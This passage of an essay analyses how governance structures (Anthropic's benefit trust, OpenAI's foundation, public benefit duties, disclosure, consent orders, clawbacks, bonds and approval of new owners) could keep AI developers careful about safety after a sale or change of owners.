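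The trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they gain nothing from a lapse in care and lose no money if customers leave. The trust therefore relies on a few people's judgment instead of the reputation incentive. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, calls this "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in Stokel-Walker (2026), *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, and they choose their own successors. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

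Press accounts differ on whether the trust controls three or four of the seven seats. According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the trust elects three directors alone and nominates a fourth, but nobody can appoint or remove the fourth without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders will probably control that committee. Zinner, who worked from the final prospectus, also counts four trust seats and mentions an extra approval for one of them. The October filing is consistent with this exception, since Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors.

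The founders' votes decide the other three seats. The board can split three against three, and the deciding vote then belongs to someone whom both the trust and the committee had to accept. The trust can't count on its directors to stop a release unless that person votes with them.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust can hold Anthropic to its mission only up to a point. Trustees can't make everyday decisions. Trustees who disagree with the directors have to go to the trouble of removing them, and may be unable to remove a majority. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing expressly denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who heard about a shortened safety test could advise the company to repeat the test but couldn't order the company to do so.

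### Who can dissolve the trust?

The answer has changed since 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original rule, which let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust's designers meant this as a failsafe.

NPR reported after the listing that dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Both accounts are right if the employees' Class E stock, which carries votes only on certain matters, counts in that shareholder vote. The founders' 50.1 per cent probably doesn't count, because if it did, the founders could win the vote without the employees whenever they agreed.

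A single founder can therefore stop an outside buyer from getting rid of the trust. The arrangement protects the trust less well from the founders themselves, who, as Tallarita warned, could win over the employees.

The trust also has some protection against a deal that moves the technology without selling the company. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to warn the trust before transferring a majority of its shares or a sufficiently capable model, which gives the trust's directors time to object. But the trust agreement was still secret in October 2026, and loops thought another unpublished agreement might oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

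Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. Once their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Shareholders could then replace only some of the directors in any year. Directors would have to follow the public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the trust's share.

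### What a high bid does to a board

In April 2022 Elon Musk offered about $44 billion for Twitter. The directors adopted a defence against a hostile takeover the next day and accepted the offer ten days later. Gadinis argues that the price was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders, even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum.

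Delaware law gives ordinary directors a little more freedom than this suggests. They must seek the best price once they have decided to sell a company for cash, but they can decide not to sell. In 2011 a Delaware court let the directors of Airgas, an industrial gas supplier, keep blocking an offer of $70 a share. Their staggered terms had also slowed the bidder, but the directors won by arguing that the shares were worth more than $70, which Twitter's directors could hardly have argued about their own offer.

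In the earlier auction, the careful bidder would pay 100 for a trusted developer's reputation and the careless one would pay 125. The directors of an ordinary corporation who had decided to sell for cash would have to accept the 125. The directors of a public benefit corporation may accept the 100, because they must also weigh the company's public purpose and the people its conduct affects. At that price, the sellers would still receive the full value of an intact reputation, so they would have the same reason to keep the company's record clean.

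However, the law allows these directors to refuse a careless buyer but does not require them to. Delaware law protects them whichever way they decide, as long as they balance the different interests in good faith. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so a stranger harmed by the company's AI cannot. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth. Shareholders who wanted the higher price are also more likely to sue than those who worried about the higher bidder.

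A company can also drop the form. Since 2020, Delaware's default rule has required only board approval and a simple majority of votes, though a company's charter can require more. xAI gave up a similar status in Nevada, and most people didn't notice. Courts have had few chances to rule on how the duty works in a takeover. Ortutay notes that the listed companies with this form, such as the eyewear maker Warby Parker, are all much smaller than Anthropic.

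### OpenAI's foundation and the two attorneys general

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. A buyer of every share the Foundation doesn't own would hold about 74 per cent of the company but couldn't appoint any directors. The Foundation kept these powers in the restructuring of October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the new structure if OpenAI accepted certain conditions.

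The most unusual condition requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. Anthropic's directors have to balance the two. If OpenAI's directors followed this rule exactly, they would give no weight to what shareholders could gain from a lapse in safety or security.

The foundation's safety committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. The Delaware conditions also required the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who don't serve on the company's board. Paul Christiano became a foundation director in September 2026, a month before that deadline, and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting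 observer.

But the committee has to decide to intervene. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework the chief executive, or someone designated in his place, makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. If the committee hears only that a model passed its tests, it has no reason to use its power. Many of the foundation's directors also serve on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, thinks the conditions are stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but says of these directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

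Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023 shows that a board can't enforce a decision if employees side with the executive. But an independent review later attributed his dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, so the episode doesn't show how employees would react if a committee stopped a dangerous release.

OpenAI can't remove these conditions quietly, because it must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance. But future attorneys general could agree to weaker terms. The two attorneys general could set conditions only because a charity controlled OpenAI. They had no similar opportunity when SpaceX absorbed xAI or when Anthropic listed its shares.

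### Could disclosure matter more than the trust?

Gadinis thinks that being publicly listed may keep Anthropic as honest as its special structure does. Investors will ask many questions, and the company will answer them, partly because the law requires it and partly to earn investors' trust. In the model, these answers raise the chance of discovery. If that chance rose from 20 to 30 per cent, the limit would rise from 18 to 27 for a permanent owner and from 6.5 to 9.8 for the owner with the 30 per cent chance of leaving.

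Disclosure law also applies to whoever controls a listed company, and founders can't remove it by a vote. OpenAI doesn't have to make these disclosures while its shares are unlisted. As Aprill told Stokel-Walker, outsiders struggle to judge how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and a skipped test that might harm strangers ten years from now may not qualify. The duty can also end when a buyer takes the company off the stock market, as Musk did with Twitter, which then stopped publishing quarterly accounts. A buyer who wanted to hide a fall in safety spending could do the same, though at Anthropic the founders would first have to agree to sell.

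### Promises that pass to the buyer

A seller can write its values into the contract of sale. When Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board that had authority over the brand's social mission and whose members Unilever couldn't easily remove.

The arrangement lasted more than 20 years and ended badly. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the territories Israel occupies. Fortune (2026) reports that US states then withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream there. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, conclude that the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. They think this danger can explain why Anthropic's rules at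 the time gave a large majority of investors a "kill switch" over its trust.

Harm to Unilever's investors isn't a strong objection if the arrangement is meant to protect other people. The sale of the Israeli business is a more serious problem because it shows that an owner can comply with a contract and still move the disputed activity somewhere the guardians have no power. A buyer of an AI developer could leave its safety board in place and train the next model in another subsidiary.

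British takeover rules can make a buyer's public promises enforceable. In 2010 the American food company Kraft said it could keep a Cadbury factory open, then announced its closure within days of winning control. The Takeover Panel, which oversees bids for British companies, publicly criticised Kraft and later changed its rules so that it could enforce such promises in court. When the Japanese investor SoftBank bought the chip designer Arm in 2016, it promised under the new rules to double Arm's British workforce within five years. That promise expired in September 2021, and six months later Arm announced it would cut up to 15 per cent of its staff worldwide. A bidder for an AI developer could promise a minimum budget for safety testing in the same way, but that promise would probably expire too.

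Large customers can also protect themselves by contract, by insisting on the right to cancel if their supplier changes owners. A buyer they distrust would then expect to lose their business and would offer less for the company, so the seller would have a reason to choose a careful buyer. Anthropic's five largest customers could probably get such a clause, but an ordinary subscriber has no protection beyond canceling.

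A consent order is a settlement in which a company accepts duties that a government agency can enforce. These duties usually last 20 years and usually bind any successor. Twitter accepted a consent order in 2011 over its handling of users' data. In May 2022 it paid $150 million for breaking the order and agreed to stricter terms, which still applied when Elon Musk bought the company that October.

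That December, Musk told staff to give outside journalists full access to the company's internal systems. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said long-serving employees refused to allow direct access because it could have broken the order. In 2023 a court rejected the company's request to end or loosen the order. This is a rare documented case of a duty that predated a sale changing what the new owner's staff did, but it depended on employees who knew about the order and were willing to act on it. An agency can normally get an order only after accusing a company of breaking the law, so if a developer has not been accused, there would normally be no order to bind its next owner. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack could end in such an order.

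### Penalties that follow the seller

Someone who sells a company before a lapse comes to light normally keeps the money. The American Superfund law of 1980 makes an exception for toxic waste. Whoever owned or operated a site when the waste was dumped there may have to pay for the clean-up, even decades after selling the site. A contract can require the buyer to reimburse the seller, but it can't cancel the seller's liability to the government.

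The effect on a departing owner can be large. Suppose a lapse has a one in five chance of coming to light after five years, and the former owner would then owe 100. That prospect would deter a lapse that saves the owner up to about 12, the same as for a permanent owner with a reputation worth 100.

The main weakness of liability is that the company usually owes the money, not its owners. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries' pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) found that some subsidiaries whose parents gained protection from the ruling increased their toxic emissions by 5 to 9 per cent, apparently because they invested less in pollution control. A large company could likewise put a risky AI project in a subsidiary with few assets.

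AI developers already face ordinary lawsuits. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt rules that treat software as a product and make its manufacturer liable for defects, generally for ten years. Both kinds of claim can continue after a developer changes owners, but no special rule makes its former shareholders pay. In a bankruptcy such as Character.AI's, a court can let the buyer acquire the assets without taking on the claims.

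Delayed pay affects individuals more directly. Carrie Tolstedt ran the retail division of the American bank Wells Fargo, where staff had opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. She announced her retirement in July 2016, two months before regulators fined the bank. The bank eventually took back about $66 million of her shares and options, which it could do fairly easily because she hadn't yet received the shares or used the options. Recovering money that an executive has already spent is much harder, and a board of the executive's former colleagues often has to decide whether to try.

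US stock exchanges have required listed companies to have clawback policies since 2023, so Anthropic and SpaceX need them. But the rule covers only bonuses and similar pay based on accounts that later prove wrong. It would not apply to an executive who cut short a safety test, or to the shares that founders received when they started the company.

In a private sale, the buyer can hold back part of the price. Suppose the owner is certain to sell next year, and a lapse would surface the year after, if at all. If the buyer can keep 50 of the price if a lapse surfaces, the seller will turn down savings of up to about 8. The first settlements over Character.AI came less than 18 months after Google's deal with the company. If Google had held back some of the money for three years to pay such claims, the founders would have shared the cost.

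### Money set aside in advance

A bond works even if the company later runs out of money. Since 1977, American coal companies have had to post one before starting a surface mine, and they get it back only after restoring the land. If they sell the mine first, the new operator must post its own bond, so the protection continues under the new owner.

A bond could deal with harms that exceed the company's value. The developer that earlier refused to spend 5 to make a disaster less likely would spend it if it also stood to forfeit a bond of about 456 after a disaster.

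In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a similar requirement for oil and gas producers in Texas. Small producers substantially improved their environmental records but also produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. This fits Shavell's warning that such rules can push companies with few assets out of an industry, though many of these companies had low costs mainly because others paid for the damage they caused.

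Bonds fail when governments make them too easy to provide. Several states accepted large coal companies' promises to pay, and when three of the largest companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, more than $2 billion of those promises had no money behind them. Nobody knows how large a bond for an AI developer should be, and Anthropic has warned investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes compulsory insurance together with extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become disasters. Courts could collect those damages while the company still existed.

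### Approval before a sale

Nobody can take over an American nuclear reactor without the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which checks whether the buyer has the money and skills to run it safely. A similar rule for AI could exclude careless bidders, however much they offered.

But an official who can refuse a sale can also demand other things in return for approving it. In July 2025 the Federal Communications Commission approved the sale of Paramount, which owns CBS, after the buyer promised to appoint someone to review complaints of political bias and to have no diversity programmes. If Anthropic had needed approval for a sale during its dispute with the Department of War, the government could have required it to drop its restrictions as a condition of approval.

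Approval rules can also miss deals in which nobody buys the company, though Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff counted as a merger. It cleared the deal because it saw no serious threat to competition. Britain also requires approval, on national security grounds, before anyone buys more than a quarter of certain AI companies, and a purchase without it is void. The United States can block foreign buyers for security reasons and any buyer whose purchase would reduce competition. Neither government checks whether the new owner will test models as carefully as the old one.

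### What applies to AI developers in December 2026

The broadest existing duties come from a California law that applies to companies based on what they do, whoever owns them. Since January 2026, it has required large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. It also forbids false statements about whether they are following the framework. A buyer who keeps training such models has the same duties from the first day of ownership.

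The law lets the state enforce a safety undertaking, but the developer still chooses much of the undertaking's content. A new owner can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law probably encourages care more by making lapses easier to discover than by imposing fines.

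| Arrangement | Who can undo or weaken it | Status for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that elects most directors | All seven founders with a majority of voting shareholders | In force at Anthropic |
| Nonprofit that appoints every director | The nonprofit, after notice to two attorneys general | In force at OpenAI |
| Public benefit form | The board and shareholders | In force at Anthropic and OpenAI; dropped by xAI |
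| Published safety framework | The developer can rewrite it; lawmakers can repeal the duty | In force in California |
| Enforceable promises by a bidder | They expire on a date the bidder chooses | Available in British takeovers |
| Clawback of executives' pay | The stock exchanges and their regulator | In force for listed developers, but only for errors in accounts |
| Former owners' liability for later harm | Lawmakers | No special rule for AI |
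| Bond or compulsory insurance for catastrophes | Lawmakers | Proposed |
| Approval of a new owner's safety record | Lawmakers | No such test; only security and competition reviews |
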